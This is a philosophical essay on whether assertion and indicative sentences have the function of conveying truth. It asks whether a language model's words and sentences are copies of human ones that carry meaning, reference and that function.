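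Graham's main addition is that telling the truth is a social norm. In *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms* (2014), he adapts a definition from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a social norm if people generally conform to it, generally approve of conforming and disapprove of failing to, and this approval and disapproval help ensure that they conform. The first two conditions must also be common knowledge. Eating breakfast is not a social norm, because people eat it when they are hungry, whether or not anyone approves. Regular exercise isn't one either, because many people don't do it, though nearly everyone recommends it. Graham's example of a social norm is holding the door for the stranger behind you, which Americans expect and South Koreans do not.

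People enforce norms by gossiping about offenders, refusing to help them and shutting them out. Institutions can enforce norms too. Graham mentions a Jewish community in thirteenth-century Spain that marked the record of a family that had not paid its taxes, and the family's members then could not marry. Often the threat of disapproval is enough. People also come to accept norms as their own, and then feel guilt or shame when they break them. Suppose that a trader would gain 3 by lying to a customer and 1 by telling the truth. If there is an even chance of discovery, and discovery would set the trader back 5 through lost business, lost standing and shame, the lie is worth only 0.5 on average, so the trader does better by telling the truth.

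Graham suggests that the norm is roughly to provide information when someone needs it and you have it, and not to communicate anything false or misleading. As evidence that people accept something like this, he notes that they praise honesty and feel betrayed by lies, and that social scientists often list truth-telling as a standard example of a social norm. This is good evidence that people disapprove of lying. How much that disapproval explains their honesty, compared with shared interests and reputation, is an empirical question, as Graham says of the mechanisms that sustain assertion. Pettit's definition of a social norm also requires that people generally conform to it, so calling truth-telling a social norm assumes that people mostly tell the truth, and can't be used to show that they do.

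The functional argument does not depend much on which of these mechanisms is most important. If hearers keep believing assertions because many of them are true, then producing true beliefs is a function of assertion, whether speakers are honest out of friendship, prudence or shame. Whether norms of truth-telling could also apply to a language model is a further question.

### Words, sentence forms and acts

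Millikan's argument is about a grammatical form, and Graham's is about an act that people usually perform with that form. Single words may have functions too, and the three cases are worth keeping separate.

A word on its own is neither true nor false. "Canberra" has the function of getting hearers to think of a certain city, and speakers and hearers keep using it that way because both gain from having a common name for it. The word helps determine whether sentences containing it are true, but saying it does not by itself make any belief true. So words do not seem to have truth-directed functions.

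The indicative form does better, and it also helps with an objection to the whole approach. Harris, Fogal and Moss point out in *Speech Acts* that a signal needs a history of use before it can have a function, but most of the sentences people utter are new. Millikan answers that a sentence's function depends on the functions of its parts and the way they are put together. Speakers have used the words and the pattern many times before, and hearers who understand both can work out what would make the sentence true. Harris and colleagues think this may solve the problem for new sentences, but not for other improvised uses. For example, "He's tall" can mean tall for a marathon runner if that is the topic, and a remark can hint at something that nobody has used it to hint at before. They say many theorists therefore explain simple communication by functions and more flexible communication by speakers'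 intentions.

The best-known alternative to a functional view of assertion appeals to the speaker's intentions. On this view, which Paul Grice began to develop in the mid-twentieth century, to assert something is, roughly, to utter it intending that the hearer believe it and recognize this intention. The assertion's purpose then comes from the speaker's mind. On a functional view, the purpose can come at least partly from the history of the linguistic form or the practice, so it need not depend on what the particular speaker has in mind.

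People can use an indicative sentence without asserting anything, and they can also make assertions with just a phrase. Green mentions someone who says "It's raining outside" while sleepwalking, and who therefore asserts nothing. He also imagines a witness to a crime who spots the culprit in an office and hands the police a slip of paper with only the words "Mr. Pink" on it. The witness has told them who did it without using a sentence. Similarly, if someone asks where a missing horse is and I reply "Behind the barn", knowing that it has gone into the woods, I have lied using only a phrase. Green describes a language he calls Phrasish, in which speakers have only phrases like these, and argues that they could still make assertions.

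In an assertion, unlike a bare sentence, a person takes on commitments, of which Green distinguishes three. Someone who asserts that the last ferry leaves at nine is wrong if it doesn't, is insincere if she doesn't believe it, and must give good reasons if challenged. An educated guess requires less justification, and a sheer guess can only be right or wrong.

The functional argument is slightly stronger for assertion than for the indicative, because hearers form beliefs when they take somebody to be telling them something, not whenever they hear an indicative sentence. A speaker could use "He should be here by now", an example from Harris and colleagues, to make a statement, assign blame, threaten someone or play a part on stage. If producing true beliefs is what has kept the indicative in use, it did so because people have used the indicative mostly to assert things. The indicative's function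 therefore depends on the practice of assertion. If people had only ever used indicatives to tell stories, the argument would not show that indicatives have this function.

### Stories, sarcasm and examples

People also use indicative sentences to tell stories. "A stranger arrived at the inn on the last day of October" could open a novel or a police report. Readers who know it opens a novel neither complain that it is false nor come to believe it. According to Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, a storyteller normally pretends to be telling the truth about things he knows, so he uses the indicative, as a knowledgeable person would.

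Sarcasm works by a different sort of pretence. When a waiter drops a plate of food in your lap and you say "Nice job", Green suggests that you are pretending to pay a compliment and thereby expressing a low opinion of the waiter. A grammar book that prints "The hen is in the garden" displays the sentence to show readers how it works, without pretending anything. Graham similarly displays the words "birds" and "baloney" to illustrate his point that words have the function of inducing thoughts of certain things. He notes that they keep this function even when someone uses them for another purpose.

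On this last view, the sentence in a novel still has the function of producing a true belief but does not perform it, like a screwdriver that someone is using to open a tin. But writers learned to write novels from earlier novels, which readers kept reading because they enjoyed them. Sentences in fiction could therefore also have the stabilizing function of producing enjoyment, which does not depend on their truth.

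Hearers use cues such as a tone of voice, a stage or the word "novel" on a cover to tell which response is appropriate. If they could not, fiction would make assertions less reliable, because people would believe things that nobody meant them to believe.

### Truthfulness as a convention

David Lewis also had an influential theory of how truthfulness underlies language. It starts with situations in which people want to coordinate and can do so in more than one way. Keiser, in *Non-Ideal Foundations of Language*, gives the example of two friends who want to have lunch together and could go to a falafel truck or a sandwich shop. If they happened to meet at the truck last week, each will expect the other to go there again, which gives each a reason to go. After a few weeks they have a convention, though they have never discussed it. Speaking is similar because a speaker wants the hearer to understand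 the message, and many languages would work as long as both people use the same one.

For Lewis, a community speaks a language if it has a convention of being truthful and trusting in it. To be truthful is to try never to utter sentences that are not true in the language, in a definition that *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes from him. To be trusting is to believe what the sentences one hears mean in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives six conditions for such a convention:

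1. Everyone is truthful and trusting in the language.
2. Everyone believes that the others are.
3. This belief gives each person a reason to be truthful and trusting too.
4. People generally prefer that everyone conform, rather than slightly fewer than everyone.
5. Some other language could also have met conditions 3 and 4.
6. Everyone knows all of this, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Nobody meets the first condition strictly, because people lie and make jokes. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, therefore restates the theory with "ordinarily", so that a sentence means that it is raining if people ordinarily utter it when they believe that it is raining, and their hearers ordinarily come to believe this. Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, notes that Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) required only truthfulness and that Lewis added trust, the condition on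 hearers, a few years later. Schwarz asks whether Lewis had any good reason for the change. Explaining why a form persists requires looking at hearers' responses as well as speakers' behaviour, even if the trust condition might seem redundant because a hearer who expects others to utter only truths will believe them anyway.

Lewis and Millikan both use truth to explain why language works, but Lewis appeals to people's present beliefs and preferences, while Millikan appeals to history. Lewis's sixth condition requires speakers to know what everyone knows that everyone knows, which young children presumably don't, though they speak a language. Millikan doesn't require anyone to have a view about why the practice continues. If a community did meet Lewis's conditions, hearers' expectations of truth would sustain the practice, which is most of what Millikan's account requires, but a community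 could meet her conditions without meeting his.

Green accepts that the meanings of words are conventional but denies that assertion needs any further convention. He criticizes Millikan's claim that it is a convention for hearers to believe what speakers tell them. A convention has to be partly arbitrary. Shaking hands is partly arbitrary, for example, because another greeting would have worked as well. But if hearers responded to statements by disbelieving them, or by scratching their left ears, no other benefit would make up for the lost information. Lewis's theory avoids this objection because what it treats as arbitrary is which language people are truthful in. The objection also doesn't undermine the functional argument. Green suggests that cultural evolution shaped assertion to support the reliable transmission of information, which is why he thinks its main features are not arbitrary.

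In a passage reproduced in *Philosophy 190* (2014), a UC Santa Cruz course assignment, Lewis agrees that truthfulness among decent people is a social contract and says that it can also be a convention. This fits with Graham's view that people are honest partly because others would think badly of them if they weren't.

### True belief or knowledge

Kelp and Simion, in *Sharing Knowledge*, also explain assertion by its function, but they think its function is to share knowledge. On their view, a good assertion is disposed to generate knowledge in others. *FFAA and KRA* (2021), a chapter of the book, gives a functional rationale for a rule that many philosophers, following Timothy Williamson, think governs assertion, that one must assert something only if one knows it. Presumably, the rule serves this function because people who follow it are well placed to pass knowledge on.

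The two accounts differ on assertions that are true by luck. Suppose a man at a station has no idea when the last train leaves, but he confidently tells you "ten past eleven", you believe him, and he happens to be right. His assertion performed its function if that function is to produce true beliefs, but not if it is to share knowledge, because he had no knowledge to share and you acquired none.

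Millikan's way of arguing seems to favour true belief over knowledge, since your belief got you onto the train as well as knowledge would have. Kelp and Simion could reply that people would not keep asking strangers about trains if the answers were right only by luck. That is true, but it may show only that assertion has to be reliable to keep producing true beliefs, just as a heart needs oxygen to keep pumping. Graham sets aside the choice between true belief and knowledge. The choice makes little difference to whether assertion has a truth-directed function, because nobody can know something false.

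### Whether language is for something else

Keiser disputes the broader idea, which she finds in Lewis, Grice and Robert Stalnaker, that language is essentially a means for cooperative people to exchange information. She thinks this idea began as an assumption and that nobody has given much argument for it. She proposes that the main function of language is to direct other people's attention, which can serve cooperative or hostile ends.

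Some of her evidence comes from changes in pronunciation. In cities around the Great Lakes, from Milwaukee to Syracuse, many speakers have changed how they pronounce vowels, and outsiders often misunderstand them as a result. The linguist Gerard Van Herk has argued that white residents were partly setting their speech apart from that of Black people who had moved there from the South, though Keiser accepts that the cause is unsettled. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, William Labov found in the 1960s that young people who worked in fishing and farming had begun to talk more like their grandparents, probably because tourism from the mainland was threatening their way of life and the accent marked them as islanders. In both cases some speakers apparently cared more about showing which group they belonged to than about being as easy as possible to understand.

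This is a problem for Lewis, who thought that a shared interest in communicating outweighs other interests and that everyone prefers everyone else to conform. It is less of a problem for Millikan, because functions belong to particular features of speech. An accent can persist because it shows loyalty while the indicative persists because it informs people, and the islanders presumably still used the indicative to tell one another when the boats were due. So evidence about vowels does not settle what a sentence form is for.

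Keiser gives more relevant examples, one imagined and one actual. In the first, a community speaks English but nearly always ironically. Lewis responds that they would speak a related language, in which each sentence means what they use it to convey, but Keiser doubts that metaphor and other non-literal speech are systematic enough for this to work in general. She also notes that teachers still teach Latin, though people rarely if ever use it to exchange information. On Millikan's theory, we can say that Latin indicatives acquired their function when the Romans used them to tell each other things. Whether they still have it depends on how far back we look, as it does with penguins' flippers and the function of flying. A pupil who writes in Latin that the farmer is in the field is copying the form because the exercise requires it, not to tell anyone where the farmer is.

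The proposal about attention is harder to assess. Someone who tells you that the bridge is closed directs your attention to the bridge, perhaps before producing any belief. But attention alone does not explain why you take another road. If hearers had only attended to such statements and never believed them, people would have had much less reason to make them. Directing attention may well be what all uses of language have in common, but the indicative could still have a more specific function.

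Persuasion makes it harder to show that indicative sentences have the function of conveying truths. Advertisers and politicians use these sentences because they change what people buy and how they vote, and would often be as happy with a false belief as a true one. Harris and colleagues quote Millikan as saying that a proper function of the indicative is to induce belief, with no mention of truth. But indicative sentences can keep inducing belief only if some are true, because hearers would otherwise stop believing them. Persuasion isn't needed in the same way, since people would still have plenty of reason to inform one another without it. It could still be another function of the indicative. If some kinds of statement have persisted because they mislead people profitably, then misleading people is also one of their functions by Millikan's definition.

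Keiser's worry about power adds to the difficulty. She thinks people who seldom face hostile or manipulative speech find it easy to treat it as an exception. Millikan's second premise depends on hearers who can withdraw their belief when it does not benefit them, but some hearers have no other source. A tenant who relies on a landlord's notices, or a prisoner who relies on the guards, may go on believing a source that is only slightly better than none. Their trust may still benefit them enough to meet the threshold, but the speaker can get away with far more falsehood than a hearer with other sources would tolerate.

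Polite phrases often have an obvious function that has little to do with truth. A guest who says "It was a lovely evening" is mainly thanking the host, and the host would be tactless to treat it as a report. "I'm fine, thanks" is closer to a greeting than to a description of the speaker's health. These phrases may persist because they show goodwill, whether or not they are true. But a compliment is more valuable when the hearer thinks it might be sincere, and it would lose that extra value if every compliment were false.

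Expressions of group loyalty can depend even less on truth. When supporters of a football club at the bottom of the league sing that theirs is the greatest team in the world, other supporters learn that the singers are on their side, but not by believing what the words mean. Such sentences could persist for generations while being false every season. For them, the argument from hearers' benefits supports a function of showing loyalty. It supports a truth-conveying function for the indicative only where hearers believe what the sentence means and act on it, as they do when the same supporters tell one another that kick-off is at three.

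## Whether a model's sentences are copies of human ones

When a football supporter tells another that kick-off is at three, the sentence's function is to give the hearer a true belief, because it copies a form that people have long used for that purpose. A language model's sentence can inherit this function only if it is also a copy. But a model generates its sentences one token at a time, and many of them match no sentence in its training text, so it is not obvious what they would be copies of.

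Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's words and sentences belong to the same line of copies as ours. Grindrod wants to know whether models use language meaningfully or only mimic it, and applies Millikan's theory, on which the meaning of an expression depends on its ancestry and not on what its producer has in mind. In steps, the argument is:

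1. An occurrence of a linguistic device, such as a word or a sentence form, is meaningful if it belongs to the device's lineage, the line of copies that runs back through earlier uses.
2. It belongs to the lineage if the device's stabilizing function helps to explain why it appeared on that occasion.
3. Pretraining makes a model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the device where they did, and the model's outputs depend on those factors.
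4. So the device's stabilizing function helps to explain why it appears in the model's output.
5. So the model's words and sentences are meaningful.

The third step needs the most support. People write "it's raining" when they have a reason to mention rain, perhaps to explain why they stayed in or why someone should take an umbrella. These reasons create a pattern in where the phrase occurs, and a model will predict the phrase better if its calculations reflect whatever produces that pattern. Statisticians call such an unrecorded factor a latent variable.

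Grindrod gives two sorts of evidence that training on bare text can uncover latent variables. In 2013 researchers trained a small network to predict missing words, and it learned a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was about the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", though nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. Later, researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal states of a model called BERT, and these could identify a word's part of speech and whether two expressions referred to the same thing.

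These findings concern grammar and some aspects of meaning. They do not show that a model represents what a phrase is for, such as getting a hearer to believe that it is raining. But the third step requires only that what people used the phrase for has shaped the text, and that the text has shaped the output.

### From an ant to a language model

We can apply Millikan's test for copying to a string of words by asking what would have had to be different in human speech or writing for the string to come out differently.

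The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that happens to trace a line in the sand in the shape of a sentence. The ant would have walked the same path if English had never existed, so the line is not a copy of anything.

A parrot's "good morning" depends on human speech, but only on how that speech sounds. If its owner had used the same words to call the dog, the parrot would have made the same sound.

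A photocopier's output depends on every mark on the page but on nothing else about the author's language, so it would copy gibberish just as faithfully. Its copies of meaningful text are still meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine that a page from a biography of Shakespeare comes loose and flies into a broken photocopier, which accidentally prints copies of it. The name "Shakespeare" on those copies still refers to the poet.

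The fourth case is a very simple language model that chooses each word using only the previous one. Suppose its training text is "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat ate the fish". "The" comes before "dog" once, "cat" twice and "fish" once, so the model chooses among those words in those proportions. It could output "The dog chased the fish", a sentence that nobody wrote, or "The dog chased the cat ate the fish", since each pair of neighbouring words appears in the text. Its output depends only on which words follow which in the text, and how often. People's choice of words often depends on something further back. We write "The keys to the cabinet are missing" because of "keys", but a model that uses only "cabinet" will usually continue with "is". Grindrod concludes that such a model captures so little about why people chose their words that the words' functions can't explain its output.

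A large language model's output depends on its whole input, which can run to many thousands of words. Hardly any single human sentence affects that output. If one blogger had written "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", the model's answer about Australia's capital would almost certainly be the same. But if Australia had chosen Melbourne, most writers would have named Melbourne, and so would the model. The output also depends on how people use a phrase. If English speakers had used "it's raining" to say goodbye, it would appear at the end of letters, and a model trained on those letters would put it there, whereas the parrot's output would not have changed in this way.

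A model's output can still be called a copy even though it depends on many originals. Millikan's families include things copied from the same originals, and a child also learns the word "dog" from hundreds of uses, few of which make any difference individually.

These cases raise a problem for Grindrod's second premise, because it is unclear what role the function must play in the explanation. On a strict reading, the producer must be sensitive to what the device is for. The parrot and the previous-word model then fail, but so does the photocopier, whose copies are plainly meaningful. On a looser reading, the function only has to be somewhere in the causal history. The photocopier then passes, but so do the previous-word model and the parrot, which heard its phrase only because the phrase works as a greeting. So neither reading both separates the previous-word model from the large one and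 gives the right answer about the photocopier. It seems better to ask what each copies. The photocopier and the previous-word model both copy words, but only the photocopier reliably copies the way people put them together.

### Text from a library

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view "bibliotechnism" and work out what it implies about meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has what they call basic meaning, because the biographer has beliefs and intentions. The same word in a printed copy of the biography has derivative meaning, because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote. If models are like libraries, their text can have only derivative meaning. But when a model produces a sentence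 nobody has written before, no such chain seems to connect it to a human original.

Lederman and Mahowald approach the difficulty by considering simpler programs. One prints words picked at random from its training text. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning. But if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald do not count the result as a meaningful sentence, because the words came together by chance. Another program takes a sentence that someone wrote and replaces each name in it with a name from elsewhere. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This new sentence is false but meaningful, because the name comes from one human text and the rest of the sentence, including its grammar, comes from another.

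A large language model does not start from a single human sentence, so something else must hold its words together. Lederman and Mahowald call this the "glue". Grammar alone is not enough, since an earlier experiment that replaced the words of ordinary sentences with others of the same grammatical kind produced strings such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald propose that the glue is intelligibility, which they illustrate with clear cases but do not fully define. As a rough test, a model passes on intelligibility if it reliably produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and fails to do so when trained on unintelligible text. Today's models obviously meet the first condition. For the second, they rely on the expectation, which needs no experiment, that a model trained on gibberish would output gibberish.

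Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that the test lets too much vary at once. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistical properties as ours. A model trained on those texts would presumably end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility and not to intelligibility itself.

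A photocopier would fail this test too, because a photocopied page of English* could have exactly the same marks as a photocopied page of English. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies usually have the meaning of their originals, so a machine's copies can keep their meaning even if the machine is not sensitive to meaning. The test also does not show that what words mean plays no part in explaining a model's output. A smoke alarm would sound just the same if the smoke came from a machine in a theatre, but when a house is on fire, the fire is still the reason the alarm sounds. In the same way, what people use words for affects what they write, and what they write affects the model. The test holds the text fixed, which blocks the only route by which meaning could affect the output.

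Their other comparison is harder to answer. Photocopies keep the meaning of their originals because photocopiers change so little. A handwritten copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* with enough mistakes would no longer mean what Carson meant. A language model changes far more than a careless copyist does, because it recombines what it has picked up from millions of books instead of reproducing them.

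Language models work with tokens, which need not be whole words. The software that splits text into tokens starts with single characters and merges those that often occur together, so "ee" may become a token because it is common in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this step already loses information about which pieces of text carry meaning. Lederman and Mahowald answer a similar worry by comparing a model to a photocopier, which copies words because it reliably turns pages of words into pages of words, even though it responds only to ink. Likewise, a model trained on single letters would be copying words if it reliably produced real ones. Millikan's definition supports this answer, because it concerns how the output depends on the original and not the machinery in between. The definition also suggests that when a model recombines pieces of human text, the pieces may be copies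 even if the resulting sentence is not.

### Names that have a history

Names are a harder case than most words, because a name has to pick out one particular thing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants at a picnic happen to form its shape. In the other, a student called Luke texts it to someone after reading it in a short article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke has made a false claim about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, while the ants have made no claim at all. Although Luke has never met Peano and his only substantial belief about him is wrong, his word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

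Some critics argue that models cannot refer to anything because they have access only to strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training text have histories of use, which can connect a word to a thing even if the user knows nothing about those histories. In their view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers who use them. They think its ability to converse in ordinary ways suggests that it does, but they consider the question unsettled.

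The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that when a model outputs "Obama", the name refers to the same man as in its training texts. Koch uses Kripke's account of names, on which each speaker must intend to use a name as their source used it. Koch grants that models may have no intentions, but thinks their design can take the place of this one, because developers build them to apply words as the training texts do.

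Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that the training texts serve only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as links in a chain of communication. If he counted how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books, the count would be the same whether or not Kant had expressed thoughts in his sentences. Wheeler thinks the same is true of the model's training. He relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence, since he accepts that ChatGPT cannot introspect. But developers do use the text in roughly the way he describes.

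This may well show that a model is not a link in Kripke's kind of chain, but its words could still be copies. A digital photocopier also treats a page only as data, measuring how dark each spot is and printing dots to match, yet it makes copies. The comparison with counting is misleading because a count produces a number, while a model produces the words that people wrote in similar places. Wheeler agrees that a model's sentences could not be true or false if people had not written the training texts intentionally. He thinks that if an accident of nature produced an exact duplicate of a language model, its output would not state truths. He traces the connection with meaning through the purposes of the model's designers, which have more to do with the model than with the copying.

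Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as people is also open to question. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, points out that the training text may include someone's description of a beach ball in front of them as red, which no model without perception could give in that way. Green thinks a simpler argument is enough to show that models' words have their ordinary meanings. It relies on what the British philosopher J. L. Austin called a "phatic act", which is uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and conforming to a certain grammar. You can do this without knowing what the words mean. Someone who knows only that "Mbwa anabweka" is a Swahili sentence made of a noun and a verb can utter it, and it still means that the dog barks. Dust that settled in the shape of those letters would not mean this, because grammar had no effect on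 where the dust fell. Green thinks models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts.

This argument has the advantage of covering words such as "not" and "if", which name nothing and so do not fit an account based on naming. Some philosophers may doubt that phatic acts are so easy to perform, because uttering words *as* belonging to a language seems to require some grasp that they do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that engineers train the same kind of network on brain scans and protein sequences, and argue that nothing in a language model records that its data are linguistic. But even if a model does not perform phatic acts, its sensitivity to grammar is good evidence that, unlike the dust, it has copied grammatical patterns.

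### Names that have none

Lederman and Mahowald's own objection to the library view concerns new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give only true facts. It described a "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him. They also proposed a task in which the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. They expected models to manage this but did not test it systematically.

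Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the new name might be connected with Robespierre through the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers, its developers, the user or the reader. They expect that a model trained without the ratings would do about as well, so the raters' intentions don't seem necessary. The developers' purposes don't seem necessary either, since it would be odd if the name referred when they wanted a chatbot but not when they wanted a tool for calculating the probabilities of sentences. The user's intentions also seem unnecessary, because a random process could have generated the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader can make just as much sense of words that the wind has drawn in the sand.

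Lederman and Mahowald suggest instead that the simplest explanation may be that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this view some credence should count the new names as some evidence that models have intentions.

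The model copied the name "Marion" and the practice of giving someone a pseudonym and keeping to it, both of which have a long history. It could not have copied a use of "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. If the name has the function of referring to him, that function must come from whatever produced the name, just as a bee's dance gets its function of sending bees to a particular field from whatever produced the dance.

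### Whether a copy needs a speaker's intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that anything a model outputs is meaningful. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models lack them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first reason comes from ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she is talking about that. They think most people would still judge that Sita had said something false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even against the obvious interpretation. They think the same is true of words whose meaning depends on context. If Sita says that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is quite tall, she is right if she means for his age and wrong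 if she means for a human being.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages, with a different meaning in each. "There is something in the boot" may concern a car in British English and an item of footwear in Canadian English. They say the speaker's intention settles which set of conventions is in force, but they do not mean that people consciously decide this whenever they speak. Sita has the relevant intention if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

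Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack even such implicit intentions, because every stage of training teaches them to predict tokens. If a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together. They add that a model encodes "bat" with the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant, but this is true only at the start of processing. As Grindrod explains, the network then repeatedly replaces each word's vector with one that depends on the surrounding words, so by the later stages "bat" near "cricket" has a different vector from "bat" near "cave". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these vectors are also open to many interpretations, as they say all vectors are.

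The obvious reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye is that speakers can rely on other people's intentions. Luke's word referred to Peano, even though he didn't know who Peano was, because he deferred to those who had used the name before him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, but argue that deferring to other speakers itself takes an intention. Kripke pointed out that if I hear of Napoleon and give my pet aardvark the same name, I got the name from other speakers, but I am not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection and suggested that a speaker needs at most a lightweight intention to take part in the community's language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention could not determine which kind of bat someone means. They also think that deferring requires a concept of the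 person, acquired from others, that explains one's later use of the name, and they deny that models have such concepts.

The aardvark example may show less than this, because the aardvark's owner has decided to use the name in a new way, and a model that outputs "Napoleon" in an essay on Waterloo has made no such decision. Koch considers a weak version of Kripke's requirement, on which speakers refer to what their sources referred to so long as they don't intend to use the name differently. Green objects that if a woman talked about Barack Obama and then told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would doubt that she had referred to him. But her remark is strange because people normally do have such intentions, and it is less clear what to conclude about something that never has them.

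Grindrod had replied to the intention objection in general terms a year before Hattiangadi and Schoubye published their version. Following the philosopher Emma Borg, Grindrod argues that people may have needed intentions to set up a linguistic convention, but those who later follow it may not need them. On Millikan's theory, the word's lineage is enough. For ambiguous words, Grindrod mentions a proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. Grindrod also favours the idea that one occurrence of a word can have several meanings, one fixed by the speaker's intention and another by what is publicly available, which would make intentions one source of meaning among others. Grindrod admits that a lot of work remains, especially on words like "that". Philosophers who don't explain these words by intentions usually appeal to gestures and shared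 surroundings, which models mostly lack.

Another reply is that people often speak without any complex intention. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the example of a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want", without intending anyone to recognize her intention. The example counts against theories on which meaning always requires complex intentions about other people's minds. But it does little to answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because the child's wish for the cookie explains why she spoke.

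The definition of copying deals with ambiguity more directly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat is a mammal that can. They say that there is no fact about which kind of bat this concerns, and that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote it. But if English speakers had only ever called the animal by its old name, "flittermouse", the chatbot would have output "flittermouse". If they had instead called the cricket bat something else, the chatbot's answer would still have contained "bat". So "bat" in this answer copies earlier uses of the word for the animal, and we can tell this without knowing whether the chatbot intends anything.

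Names with many bearers work similarly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. They worry that on some theories the name would refer to the famous boxer, because he is the main source of what the training text says about a Muhammad. But the model would have copied the name from the customer's record in its input, so if the name in the record had been "Miriam", the message would have contained "Miriam" instead. Wheeler gives a real example with an ordinary computer program. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account, and the bank's automatic messages to "Samuel" are about whichever of them gave the bank his name.

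If someone asks a model for a random sentence and it replies "A bat is stuck in the window", there may be no fact about which family of uses its "bat" belongs to, because both may have contributed. Green accepts this result for "Aristotle", which in a model's output may be ambiguous between the philosopher and the Greek shipping magnate.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a copy of a meaningful word can be meaningless. That would refute Grindrod's first premise, but a model's words could still be copies, because reproduction does not require intentions. The objection would affect whether a model's words belong to a word's family only if the family's members are uses of the word and only someone with a purpose can use a word, which was also the doubt about the parrot.

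### Words, forms and whole sentences

There is a strong case that a model's words are copies of human ones. If Australians had given their capital a different name, models would output that name, and the same goes for nearly every common word.

The indicative form has at least as strong a claim to being a copy. English speakers say "The gate is shut" to state something and "Is the gate shut?" to ask about it. If they had always done the reverse, models trained on their writing would too. Even on a new topic, such as a gate built this morning, a model will answer in the word order that people use for statements. Unlike the parrot, the model has also copied when people use this order, so it uses it to answer questions and not to ask them.

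Patterns with gaps, such as "X is the capital of Y" or "the more you practise, the easier it gets", fall between words and sentence forms. A model may fill them with words that people have never put there, but the patterns come from people. The previous-word model copies only very short ones, while a large language model also copies longer ones. This is the main difference between the two, since both copy their words.

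Only some of a model's sentences are copies of whole human sentences. When a model outputs "To be, or not to be, that is the question", it is copying Shakespeare's line, because if the line had been different, the output would have been too. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is less clear. Many people have written those words, but a model might have produced them even if everyone had phrased the fact differently, for example as "Australia's capital, Canberra". The sentence would then match human sentences without being a copy of them. If a model summarizes a meeting from an hour ago, most of its sentences will not copy any earlier sentence. They belong to human families only through their words, patterns and grammatical form. The same is true of most sentences people utter, and Millikan thinks that a new human sentence gets its function from these same sources.

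A sentence's truth doesn't affect whether it is a copy. A model takes the words and form of "Sydney is the capital of Australia" from human writing, just as it does with "Canberra is the capital of Australia."

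## Whether the truth-conveying function is passed on with the form

When a model answers a question about Australia, it copies the indicative form from human writing. If a copy also inherits what the form is for, the answer is for giving its reader a true belief. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. People have kept writing indicative sentences partly because readers often enough gained true beliefs from them.
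2. A model outputs indicative sentences in reply to questions because people wrote them in reply to questions.
3. So the true beliefs of past readers help to explain why the model's sentence exists.
4. If an effect of past members of a family helps to explain why a later member exists, that effect is a function of the later member.
5. So the model's sentence has the function of giving its reader a true belief.

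The argument doesn't require the model to know or intend anything, and it applies to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as much as to the correct answer.

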